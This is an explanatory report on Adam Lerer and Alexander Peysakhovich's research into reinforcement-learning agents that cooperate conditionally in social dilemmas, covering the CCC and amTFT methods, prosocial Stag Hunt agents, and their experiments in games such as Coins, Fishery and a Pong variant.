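# Adam Lerer's work on conditional cooperation and prosocial agents in social dilemmas

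## The problem: why selfish learners miss outcomes that would benefit them

Adam Lerer is an artificial intelligence researcher who, in 2017 and 2018 at Facebook AI Research, wrote a series of papers with Alexander Peysakhovich on how a computer program can learn to cooperate with partners that have their own interests. The two contributed equally and randomized the order of their names. Lerer was later a corresponding author of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, which describes Cicero, a program that reached human level at this board game of negotiation and alliances. OpenAI also lists him as a contributor to its reasoning model o1.

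Two of Lerer's papers with Peysakhovich are related. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017) introduces an agent that cooperates as long as its own accumulated reward stays above a threshold, a method called CCC. They presented this work as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) makes an agent's reward depend partly on its partner's in a game called the Stag Hunt. The full preprint has been on arXiv since 2017, and a two-page extended abstract appeared in July 2018 at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems.

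Both papers start from the problem that agents that each learn to maximise their own reward often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.

### Learning agents in the company of other learners

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that brought more total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which can take input as raw as the pixels of a video game.

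With two agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. It has a set of states *S* and a set of actions for each player, *A*₁ and *A*₂. A transition function *S* × *A*₁ × *A*₂ → Δ(*S*) gives the probability of each next state, where Δ(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over *S*. A reward function *Rᵢ*: *S* × *A*₁ × *A*₂ → ℝ gives player *i*'s reward for the turn. A policy for player *i* is a map π*ᵢ*: *S* → Δ(*Aᵢ*). If the players see only part of the state, the game is partially observed, and each policy takes the player's own observation as input instead. The payoff tables of game theory are the special case with a single state.

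The simplest way to train an agent in such a game is reactive training, in which each learner maximises its own reward and treats everyone else as part of the environment. This simplifies the problem, but the other player is learning too. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, note that each player therefore experiences its partner's learning as a changing environment, and that these agents do not reason about how the other one learns. Researchers usually combine reactive training with self-play, in which agents learn by playing against each other or against copies of themselves.

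Selfish learning works very well in chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no joint benefit to miss. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in finite two-player games of this type, certain self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. This guarantee disappears once players can gain together. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out a weaker result, that if reactive learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one of them could still do better by changing its own behaviour, learning would push it to do so.

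However, players can do poorly in a Nash equilibrium. The definition requires only that no player can do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Two small games show two ways selfish learners can miss outcomes that would benefit them. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first and the partner's second.

| Row player's move | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: partner defects | Stag Hunt: partner hunts | Stag Hunt: partner forages |
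|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Defect / forage | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual cooperation yields the highest total, 6 points, but it is not an equilibrium because either player can gain 2 points by defecting alone. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. Two reactive learners that play this game once per round, with no memory of earlier rounds, can therefore settle only on mutual defection.

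The Stag Hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can each hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging brings a safe payoff regardless of the other's choice. Hunting brings more if both hunt, but a lone hunter gets gored. Joint hunting is an equilibrium because a player whose partner hunts gets 2 by hunting and only 1 by foraging. Joint foraging is also an equilibrium because foraging is better than hunting alone. Game theorists call joint hunting the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players prefer it. With the payoffs in the table above, joint foraging is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which roughly means that foraging is the better bet for a player who has no idea what the partner will do.

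Whether a player should hunt depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its partner hunting. Hunting pays 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and foraging pays 1, so the two break even at *p* = 3/4, and a player who is 70 per cent sure of its partner should forage. If hunting alone paid −8 instead of −2, the break-even point would rise to 9/10, even though the payoff for hunting together had not changed. Two untrained agents that choose at random hunt about half the time, and at *p* = 1/2 hunting earns 0 on average against 1 for foraging. Both therefore learn to forage more, which makes hunting still less attractive to the other, and the pair ends up in the safe equilibrium where both forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite earlier results in which both learning pairs and evolving populations reach this equilibrium once the payoff for hunting alone is low enough.

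Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, fear and greed. In the Stag Hunt, players defect out of fear, because their partner may not cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect out of both fear and greed, because exploiting a cooperator also yields more reward than cooperating with one. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires only one of these motives, so it includes both games. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the term more narrowly, for games in which mutual cooperation maximises total reward but each player gains by exploiting a cooperating partner. This report follows their usage from here on, so it treats the Stag Hunt as a coordination problem and not a social dilemma.

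When players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds, the Prisoner's Dilemma allows outcomes that a single round rules out, because a player can make its future cooperation depend on its partner's present behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer observe that repetition adds no better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, because the best possible outcome is already stable and the difficulty is getting learners to reach it.

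### What tit-for-tat does well

Tit-for-tat, the standard example of conditional cooperation, is a well-known answer to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested this strategy in 1981, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Under the payoffs in the table, a partner who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 per round, and so does the tit-for-tat player. A partner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to *n* + 4 points over *n* rounds. Always cooperating earns 3*n*, which is more from the third round on. Alternating between the two moves also earns less than cooperating, with an average of 2.5 per round. Against a permanent defector, the tit-for-tat player earns only one point less than it would by defecting from the start. If a partner who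 has defected returns to cooperation, tit-for-tat does the same one round later. Peysakhovich and Lerer want an agent for harder games that likewise begins by cooperating, rewards cooperators, resists exploitation and forgives. They also value a rule that can be explained to a partner in a sentence, since an incentive works only on a partner who can notice it.

They want a good strategy for one player to commit to, which is a different goal from finding an equilibrium. As an illustration, they say that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. This holds when players can make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two strict tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points each per round, whereas a partner who kept cooperating would bring both back to 3. Without mistakes, the claim is too strong,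 because a player who switches from tit-for-tat to constant cooperation still earns 3 per round and gains nothing. Either way, a designer who controls one player can ask which strategy best encourages others to cooperate, without requiring everybody to adopt it.

### Where copying the last move breaks down

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but in a Markov game a single move usually can't be classed as cooperation or defection. As Leibo and colleagues stress, cooperation there is a property of whole policies. In Coins, a game from an earlier project of Lerer's, two players walk around a 5 × 5 board on which coins of two colours appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2. Cooperating means leaving the partner's coins alone over hundreds of steps. A single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection, so copying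 it would accomplish nothing.

Coins also shows how much selfish learners can lose. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents on the game by self-play, repeating the training 100 times. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to grab every coin and earned about 2 points per game when they played each other. Agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to pick up only their own colour and earned about 68. But a selfish partner could take the cooperative agents' coins without being punished.

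Selfish learners need a memory to discover a strategy like tit-for-tat through training, because the current picture of the board does not show who took whose coin earlier. Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium too. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that even in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember just one round, learning can favor permanent defection over cooperation. They therefore prefer to build the conditional rule by hand and use learning only for its components.

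A natural fix for tit-for-tat is to train a cooperative policy and treat any departure from it as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried a harsh version, an agent that defects for the rest of the game once its partner departs from the agent's own cooperative policy. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored 2 points in Coins, no better than the selfish agents. Two separately trained cooperators will not take the same steps to a coin, so the agent kept mistaking cooperation for defection. Their own method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), instead judges each action by its expected effect on future reward.

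That still assumes the agent can see what its partner does and predict the consequences, which it often can't. Two fishers on opposite sides of a lake may never observe each other, so each can judge the other only by how many fish arrive. A rule that copies or evaluates the partner's last move can't be used in such a game. CCC is Peysakhovich and Lerer's attempt at a rule the agent can follow without seeing its partner's moves.

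In much of the older theory, players maintain cooperation in one game by threatening to defect in the next. Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional cooperators play only one game with an unknown partner, so they must detect defection, respond to it and forgive it before that game ends.

### One agent under the designer's control

Many proposed fixes for these failures would be easier to apply if one person owned all the agents. Reward shaping, for instance, adds artificial rewards that steer learners towards good states, and its usual multi-agent form changes how every agent learns. Other methods try to influence a partner's learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that these may need detailed knowledge of the game or of the rule the partner uses to update its behaviour, and that they rely on playing more than one game.

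A designer who releases one agent among other people's agents has none of this. In the extended abstract, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) describe the task as building an agent for an environment it poorly understands at first, where "there will also be other agents which we do not control". In the conditional cooperation paper, training is over when the agent meets its partner, which may be a cooperator, a cheat or something in between. In the Stag Hunt paper, both players are still learning when they meet, so our agent's behaviour affects what the other one learns. In both papers, the design question is what we can change in our own agent so that it ends up with more reward, given that the game is fixed and we don't control the partner.

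## How an agent can decide to cooperate from its own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer build a CCC agent by training a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, calculating the reward threshold from the rewards these policies produce, and letting the agent switch between them during the game.

### Training the two policies

Both policies come from self-play, and only the reward differs. For the defecting policy, π^D, each learner receives only its own reward, as in standard self-play for zero-sum games such as chess. For the cooperative policy, π^C, both learners receive the sum of the two players' rewards at every step. This removes the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation brings a total reward of 6 and exploiting a cooperator brings only 5.

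The choice of learning algorithm matters when players see only part of the game. In the fishing game, an agent's side of the lake can look the same whether it has eaten a young fish or let it swim across to its partner, although letting it go is worth more to the pair. Algorithms that estimate the value of each observation failed to learn to cooperate in this game, and Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this ambiguity was the reason. They instead used a plain policy-gradient method, which needs no such estimates and makes actions more likely if high reward followed them.

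The designer therefore needs the partner's rewards during training, even though the agent doesn't need them during play. Some recent work tries to remove this training requirement. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), learners use estimates of the others' outcomes instead of the others' actual rewards. These estimates were enough to start and sustain cooperation in all three games tested. In one, Commons Harvest, learners with the true rewards produced more, but the extra went to a few agents.

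### The threshold at work

Let ρ_CC be our agent's long-run average reward per step when both players follow π^C, and let ρ_CD be its average when it follows π^C and its partner follows π^D. The threshold is

*T* = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where the slack α lies between 0 and 1. At each step the agent follows π^C if its average reward so far exceeds *T*, and π^D otherwise. With α near 0 the agent tolerates hardly any shortfall. With α near 1 it keeps cooperating until it earns little more than a fully exploited cooperator.

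In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so a slack of 0.1 gives *T* = 2.7. Suppose both players cooperate for ten rounds, and the partner then defects twice before cooperating again.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 per round | 3 per round | 3.00 |
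| 11 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 2.73 |
| 12 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 13 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.69 |
| 14 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.86 |
| 15 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 2.87 |

The agent keeps cooperating after the partner defects in round 11, because its average reward is still just above the threshold of 2.7. The partner's defection in round 12 lowers the average below the threshold, and the agent then defects until the partner has made up the loss. The partner earns 10 points over rounds 11 to 14, but would have earned 12 by cooperating steadily.

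A partner can thus restore cooperation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". The longer the partner waits, the more reward it must give. Each round of mutual defection gives the agent a reward of 1 and puts its total another 1.7 points below the threshold, while each round in which the partner cooperates and the agent defects recovers only 2.3 points.

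### What the theorem guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for this rule, together called Theorem 1:

- **Cooperation Wins:** if the partner always follows π^C, both players' average rewards converge to what they would earn if both always cooperated.
- **Defecting Doesn't Pay:** if the partner's policy keeps the agent's long-run average below *T*, the partner earns at most ρ_DD, the average under mutual defection, which is less than it would earn under mutual cooperation.

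To see why Cooperation Wins holds, suppose a CCC agent's partner always cooperates. The theorem assumes that any mixture of the agent's two policies then earns at least ρ_CC on average in the long run. Since *T* is lower than ρ_CC, the agent's surplus over the total reward it needs eventually reaches any size we choose. After that, only a run of bad luck could bring the average back below *T*. Because the reward per step is bounded, a large enough surplus covers the worst possible run over any fixed number of steps, and after enough steps such a run becomes very improbable. So with probability as close to 1 as we like, the agent defects only a finite number of times, which doesn't affect its long-run average.

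Defecting Doesn't Pay holds because an agent whose average settles below *T* eventually follows π^D at every step. The two defecting policies form a Nash equilibrium, so no reply to π^D earns the partner more than ρ_DD. For the same reason, a CCC agent can secure at least ρ_DD in the long run against a learning partner that ends up playing its best reply. This guarantee doesn't hold against a partner willing to give up reward to harm the agent.

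The theorem doesn't rule out a partner who gains by defecting occasionally, and a calculation that goes beyond the paper shows how much it can gain. If the partner defects in a fraction *f* of rounds while the agent always cooperates, the agent averages 3(1 − *f*), which stays above 2.7 as long as *f* is below 10 per cent. The partner averages 3(1 − *f*) + 5*f* = 3 + 2*f*, which can reach nearly 3.2. For example, a partner who repeatedly cooperates ten times and then defects once earns 35 points every eleven rounds instead of 33, and the agent never responds. Neither guarantee covers this partner, since it does not always cooperate and does not push the agent below *T*. CCC therefore makes full cooperation better than full defection, but in this game the partner does best by defecting as often as it can without pushing the agent below *T*. In the long run, the partner can gain at most 2α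 points per round, so a smaller α limits the gain.

Averaging over the whole past also gives a partner credit for old cooperation. After ten cooperative rounds, the partner in the table could defect twice before the agent reacted. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, it could defect 112 times, so a partner who knows when the game ends could wait and defect in the final rounds.

The theorem does not cover two CCC agents playing each other either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without noise, they cooperate forever. But if random rewards pushed both agents' averages below 2.7, both would defect and each would earn 1 per round, so neither average could recover.

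### The assumptions behind it

The theorem requires reward ergodicity, which means that the long-run average reward from any pair of policies doesn't depend on where the game started. A game in which one player could permanently empty a lake of fish would violate this. If that player did so early on, the other player's average reward would stay low however well the first player behaved afterward.

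For some games without this property, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that the agent could use a measure of inequality in place of its own average reward. Suppose a hidden and lasting condition, such as a poor season, scales both players' rewards by the same factor. An agent with a fixed threshold would mistake the poor season for defection, but the ratio of the two players' rewards would not change. To use this measure, the agent would have to see its partner's rewards, which CCC otherwise doesn't require.

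Another assumption is that a player who sometimes defects against a cooperator earns at least as much as one who always cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies this, since each defection against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. The assumption can fail when an agent must follow a policy for several steps before it earns a reward. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing.

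They address this with two thresholds. The agent starts to defect when its average reward falls below *T*_D and cooperates again only when the average rises above a higher threshold, *T*_C. Both come from the same formula, with a smaller slack for *T*_C. With slacks of 0.1 and 0.02 in the example above, the agent would stop cooperating at 2.7 and resume at 2.94, so the partner would need a third round of apology. Measured in total reward, the gap between the thresholds widens as the game goes on. Because the reward per step is bounded, the agent has to stay with each policy for longer and longer stretches. The theorem then needs only the weaker assumption that mixing does no harm when the stretches are long enough.

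The last assumption is exchangeability. If two pairs of policies both maximise total reward, then combining one player's policy from the first pair with the other player's policy from the second must also achieve that maximum. Otherwise two willing cooperators can fail to reach it because they cooperate in different ways.

### Setting the threshold in a game that ends

Long-run averages are of limited use in a game of a few hundred steps, because an agent's reward can fall below the long-run threshold even when nobody has defected. A cooperative partner may have learned a slightly different policy from the one the agent trained with, the starting position may be unlucky, or the rewards may be random.

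Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replace the fixed threshold with one that changes over time. They simulate *k* games in which both players follow the cooperative policy, and another *k* in which the agent cooperates and its partner defects. At each step *t* they record the agent's total reward so far in every simulated game. They take the *q*-th percentile of the cooperative games, *R̄*_CC(*t*), and the mean of the exploited games, *R̄*_CD(*t*), and set

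*T̂*(*t*) = (1 − α)*R̄*_CC(*t*) + α*R̄*_CD(*t*).

The agent cooperates at step *t* if its own total reward so far is at or above a threshold. Suppose that after 100 steps the tenth percentile of the cooperative games is 80 points, and that exploited cooperators average 40. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 78. In the fishing game, Peysakhovich and Lerer used α = 0.05 and the tenth percentile, and ran 32 simulated games of each kind alongside the real one. A designer can also compute the thresholds once in advance.

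Lowering *q* or raising α makes the agent less likely to punish a partner who has cooperated, but it also lets more defectors go unnoticed or profit for longer. Because the percentile applies to each step separately, more than a tenth of long cooperative games may fall below *R̄*_CC at some point, even with *q* at 10 per cent. The agent takes longer to tell a defector from bad luck when rewards are very random or when the effects of the starting position fade slowly.

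### Total reward as the meaning of cooperation

Every part of CCC depends on defining cooperation as the behaviour that maximises the sum of rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider this natural in symmetric games like the ones they test, but note that people also care about inequality and social norms. When the players' positions differ, one of them can have good reason to reject the outcome with the largest total reward.

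Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they receive 4 and 1. If both choose S, they receive 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. To maximise their total payoff, both should choose B (5 points against 4). To favour the worse-off player, both should choose S. To maximise the product of their expected payoffs, they should choose between these outcomes by tossing a coin that both can see, for an average of 3 and 1.5. Stastny and colleagues argue that designers can reasonably disagree about which principle is fair.

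The sum also depends on the units of each player's rewards. If we multiplied one player's rewards by ten, training on the sum would favour that player heavily, although nothing else about the game had changed. Adding up rewards makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both players.

Rewarding equality instead can encourage defection. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a prior conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, that prisoner serves five years and the other serves three. Defection narrows the gap from five years to two, so an agent penalized for inequality has a reason to betray its partner. Demir and colleagues instead compare how well each agent does within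 its own range of possible rewards.

The total-reward definition handles this case well. Mutual cooperation has the smallest combined sentence, seven years. A CCC agent compares its reward only with what it could expect for itself, so the five extra years shift its average and its threshold equally. Cases where players disagree about how to share the benefits of cooperation are harder. A CCC agent sees only that its reward is low, so it can't tell whether its partner is cheating or holding out for a fairer split.

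### When there are several ways to cooperate

Even players who agree on the goal can fail to cooperate. Driving on the left and on the right are equally good, but two drivers who follow different conventions will crash. In such a game exchangeability fails, and a CCC agent would treat a cooperative partner who follows the other convention as a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave this problem open and mention communication as one possible solution.

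*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) considers games where nobody gains by cheating. The agent trains by self-play, but it also gets a small sample of the behaviour of the group it will join. Its training objective combines the usual reward with a term that favours policies that would have produced the observed actions. In a traffic game with ten agents, 20 separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observed actions, two from each driver, were enough to guide a new agent to the group's convention, but imitating those actions without self-play did not produce a good driver. In a Stag Hunt where ordinary self-play never found joint hunting, the method often did when given a moderate number of observations from hunters.

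Other-Play is a training method for agents that cannot observe their future partners beforehand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Two agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different ones. Picking among the nine at random earns 0.11 points on average. Other-Play trains each agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable levers have been shuffled. Conventions based on an arbitrary choice then stop working, so both agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one with a distinct payoff.

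Hu and colleagues then applied Other-Play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by shuffling the card colours. When paired with each other, agents from separate training runs averaged 2.5 points with ordinary self-play and 15.3 with Other-Play, although both kinds scored about 24 with their training partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

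Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other. Designers could agree on a tie-breaking rule beforehand, but Other-Play is meant to make such arbitrary agreements unnecessary. Differences in how Other-Play is programmed seem to matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 versions of it in one cooperative game and found that agents scored 4.85 with partners from other versions and 4.89 with partners from their own.

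These methods do not cover cases where an agent's partner may follow another convention and may also gain by cheating. Stastny and colleagues tested such a case in a version of Coins where the outcome with the largest total reward favours one player. Some of their amTFT-based agents maximised total reward, and others gave weight to equality. Pairs with different goals cooperated much less well, and agents sometimes punished a partner that was only pursuing its own idea of fairness.

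Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable goals. When the partner seems to follow a different goal, the agent draws a new one from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In their simpler game with options B and S, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no goal in common. The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts either goal ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

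## Judging a partner by results or by actions: the experiments

A CCC agent judges its partner by the rewards the agent itself receives, while an amTFT agent judges each of its partner's actions by the action's expected effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested CCC in a game where the agent can't see its partner, then compared the two methods in games where both can work.

### Three measures of a good strategy

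Peysakhovich and Lerer scored strategies with three measures from their amTFT paper. Let *S*₁(*X*, *Y*) be the average total reward of a player using strategy *X* against a partner using *Y*, and *S*₂(*X*, *Y*) the partner's reward. C stands for always following the cooperative policy and D for always following the defecting one.

- **SelfMatch(*X*) = *S*₁(*X*, *X*)** is what a player earns when its partner uses the same strategy.
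- **Safety(*X*) = *S*₁(*X*, D) − *S*₁(D, D)** compares a player's reward against a defector with what it would get by defecting too. A large negative value means that defectors can exploit the strategy.
- **IncentC(*X*) = *S*₂(*X*, C) − *S*₂(*X*, D)** is how much more the partner earns by cooperating than by defecting. If it is negative, the partner does better to defect.

In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, tit-for-tat has a SelfMatch of 30, a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 16. Constant cooperation has the same SelfMatch, but its Safety is −10 and its IncentC is −20.

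IncentC compares only a partner who always cooperates with one who always defects. CCC allows a partner to defect just often enough to avoid punishment, but such a partner would not affect any of these scores.

### Fishing with an unseen partner

In Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and each sees and moves around only its own 5 × 5 half. Young fish appear at random and swim to the other side, maturing on the way. An agent catches a fish by walking over it, and earns 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. An agent that catches a young fish therefore gets 1 point but takes away its partner's chance to earn 3.

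Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under the selfish and cooperative reward schemes. The selfish agents tried to eat every fish, while the cooperative ones let the young fish cross. In 22 matchups against pure cooperators and pure defectors, CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and soon stopped letting the defectors exploit them.

The researchers then held a tournament of 1,000-step games in which agents met only partners they had never trained with. CCC agents did well with each other, defectors could not easily exploit them, and their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting. These results are good evidence that the threshold can tolerate small differences between separately trained cooperators. However, all the partners came from the same training procedure, so we can't tell from the tournament how CCC would handle an agent designed differently by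 someone else.

### How amTFT punishes a deviation

amTFT, which has to see its partner's actions, uses the same two kinds of policy as CCC but a different rule for switching between them:

1. After each partner action, the agent estimates how much the partner gained by it. It simulates the game many times from the partner's actual action, and equally often from the action that the cooperative policy recommends. Both players cooperate from then on in every simulation. The difference in the partner's average reward is the debit for that step.
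2. The agent adds up these debits and cooperates as long as the total stays below a set limit.
3. Once the total exceeds the limit, the agent runs more simulations to find out how many steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than the debit multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1.
4. The agent defects for that many steps, resets the debit to zero and cooperates again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a partner who defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 2 points less than mutual cooperation would. With a safety factor of 1.5, the punishment has to take away more than 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. The partner earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over the three rounds, and would have earned 9 by cooperating.

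An action that matches the cooperative policy adds nothing to the debit, so a partner can't build up credit by cooperating and use it to defect later. Lerer and Peysakhovich accordingly prove a stronger guarantee for amTFT than for CCC. It assumes perfect estimates and no noise, and that the partner would lose sufficiently more from lasting mutual defection than it could gain from any single deviation. Under these conditions, even a partner who knows everything about the game does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent cooperates. In practice the agent must tolerate some estimation error, which weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate.

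An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after punishing its partner, whatever the partner did during the punishment. This makes amTFT forgiving, but a permanent defector can exploit the agent again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that the agent could raise the safety factor each time.

They tested amTFT in Coins, with 1,000 games for each pair of strategies. The amTFT agents kept most of the benefit of cooperating with each other, with a SelfMatch of 63 compared with 68 for pure cooperators. They also lost far less to defectors, with a Safety of −16 compared with −58. A partner earned 33 points less by defecting against an amTFT agent than by cooperating with it (an IncentC of 33), but earned 41 points more by defecting against a pure cooperator (an IncentC of −41).

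Those partners followed fixed policies, but in another experiment Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a fixed agent with a new, selfish agent that was still learning Coins. The new agent learned to exploit a pure cooperator and to grab every coin when its partner was a defector. With an amTFT agent as its partner, it learned to cooperate, and both players scored more points than two selfish agents would. Even a designer who cares only about their own agent's score would therefore have a reason to choose amTFT over a purely selfish agent.

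The researchers tried and failed to repeat this in a version of the video game Pong. In that game, the learner responds to the threat of punishment only if it gives a lot of weight to distant rewards, and their training algorithm was unstable under those conditions.

### Pong with a penalty for winning

In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if neither ever scores. Cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish agents tried to win every point.

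Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with amTFT using the 18 pairs of agents they had trained for the amTFT paper. They also ran a risky version of the game, in which the player who concedes a goal loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2 points per goal.

| Strategy | Ordinary: SelfMatch | Ordinary: Safety | Ordinary: IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Risky: Safety | Risky: IncentC |
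|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC scored slightly better than amTFT on all three measures, but the differences are too small to rank the two. In the amTFT paper, amTFT had a Safety of −1 with the same trained agents, instead of −5.2. CCC's clearer advantage is that it can reuse its precomputed thresholds, while an amTFT agent needs new simulations whenever its partner does something unexpected, or else a very accurate learned estimate of the partner's future reward. CCC also did as well as amTFT-type methods in Coins on a larger, 8 × 8 board.

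In the risky game, CCC's IncentC became negative, so its partner now earned more by defecting. This happened because an agent that looks only at its own rewards could miss the defection or notice it late. The scores in the table imply that a defector scored about 12 goals per game against a pure cooperator. There is a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) that none of 12 goals causes the other player a loss, which would leave such an agent with no sign that its partner was defecting. In the other games, the first loss might come late, since it takes ten goals on average.

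CCC can easily overreact to a loss. A single loss of 20 points puts the agent far below its threshold, and it would have to score nearly 20 goals to recover. It would probably defect for the rest of the game, even if the partner had scored by accident.

amTFT avoids this problem because it looks at the partner's expected gain, which is the same whether or not the agent happens to lose 20 points. It still needs more simulations than in the ordinary game to get reliable estimates.

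These numbers are noisy, too. A pure cooperator doesn't react to rewards, so it should lose about 24 points to a defector in either version. It lost 24.3 on average in the ordinary game and 29.4 in the risky one, which suggests that chance can shift a score by about 5 points. CCC's Safety fell by 7.6 points and its IncentC by 9. The exact size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but we'd expect a decline given how CCC works.

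The risky games lasted 1,000 steps. In a much longer game, the average loss per goal would settle near 2 points and CCC would detect the defector, as its long-run guarantee implies.

### Intentions and outcomes

Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT "intention-based" because it evaluates an action by the consequences one could expect when the partner chose it. They illustrate the difference from CCC with a game in which one player divides money by rolling either a die that usually gives an even split or one that usually gives an unfair split. An outcome-based agent like CCC would treat the player as a defector if the fair die happened to produce an unfair split, but not if the unfair die happened to produce an even one. An intention-based agent would treat the player as a defector only for choosing the unfair die, whatever split it produced.

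This is a simplified form of an experiment with people by Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*. One participant divided $10 with another by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die favoured a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any split. The second participant knew which die the first had chosen and could respond after the roll. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that these responses depended heavily on the result of the roll and much less on the choice of die.

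Punishing somebody for bad luck may seem irrational. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute it to social rules of thumb that work reasonably well across many situations, even if they aren't the best response in each one.

How people judge a partner may also depend on what they are deciding. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a later experiment with two dice, in which some participants could reward or punish the roller and others could choose whether to play with the same roller again. The researchers expected punishment to depend on both the die and the result, but the choice of partner to depend only on the die, because they reasoned that a person's intentions predict their future behaviour better than an accident does. CCC and amTFT agents can't leave, so their only response to a bad partner is to defect.

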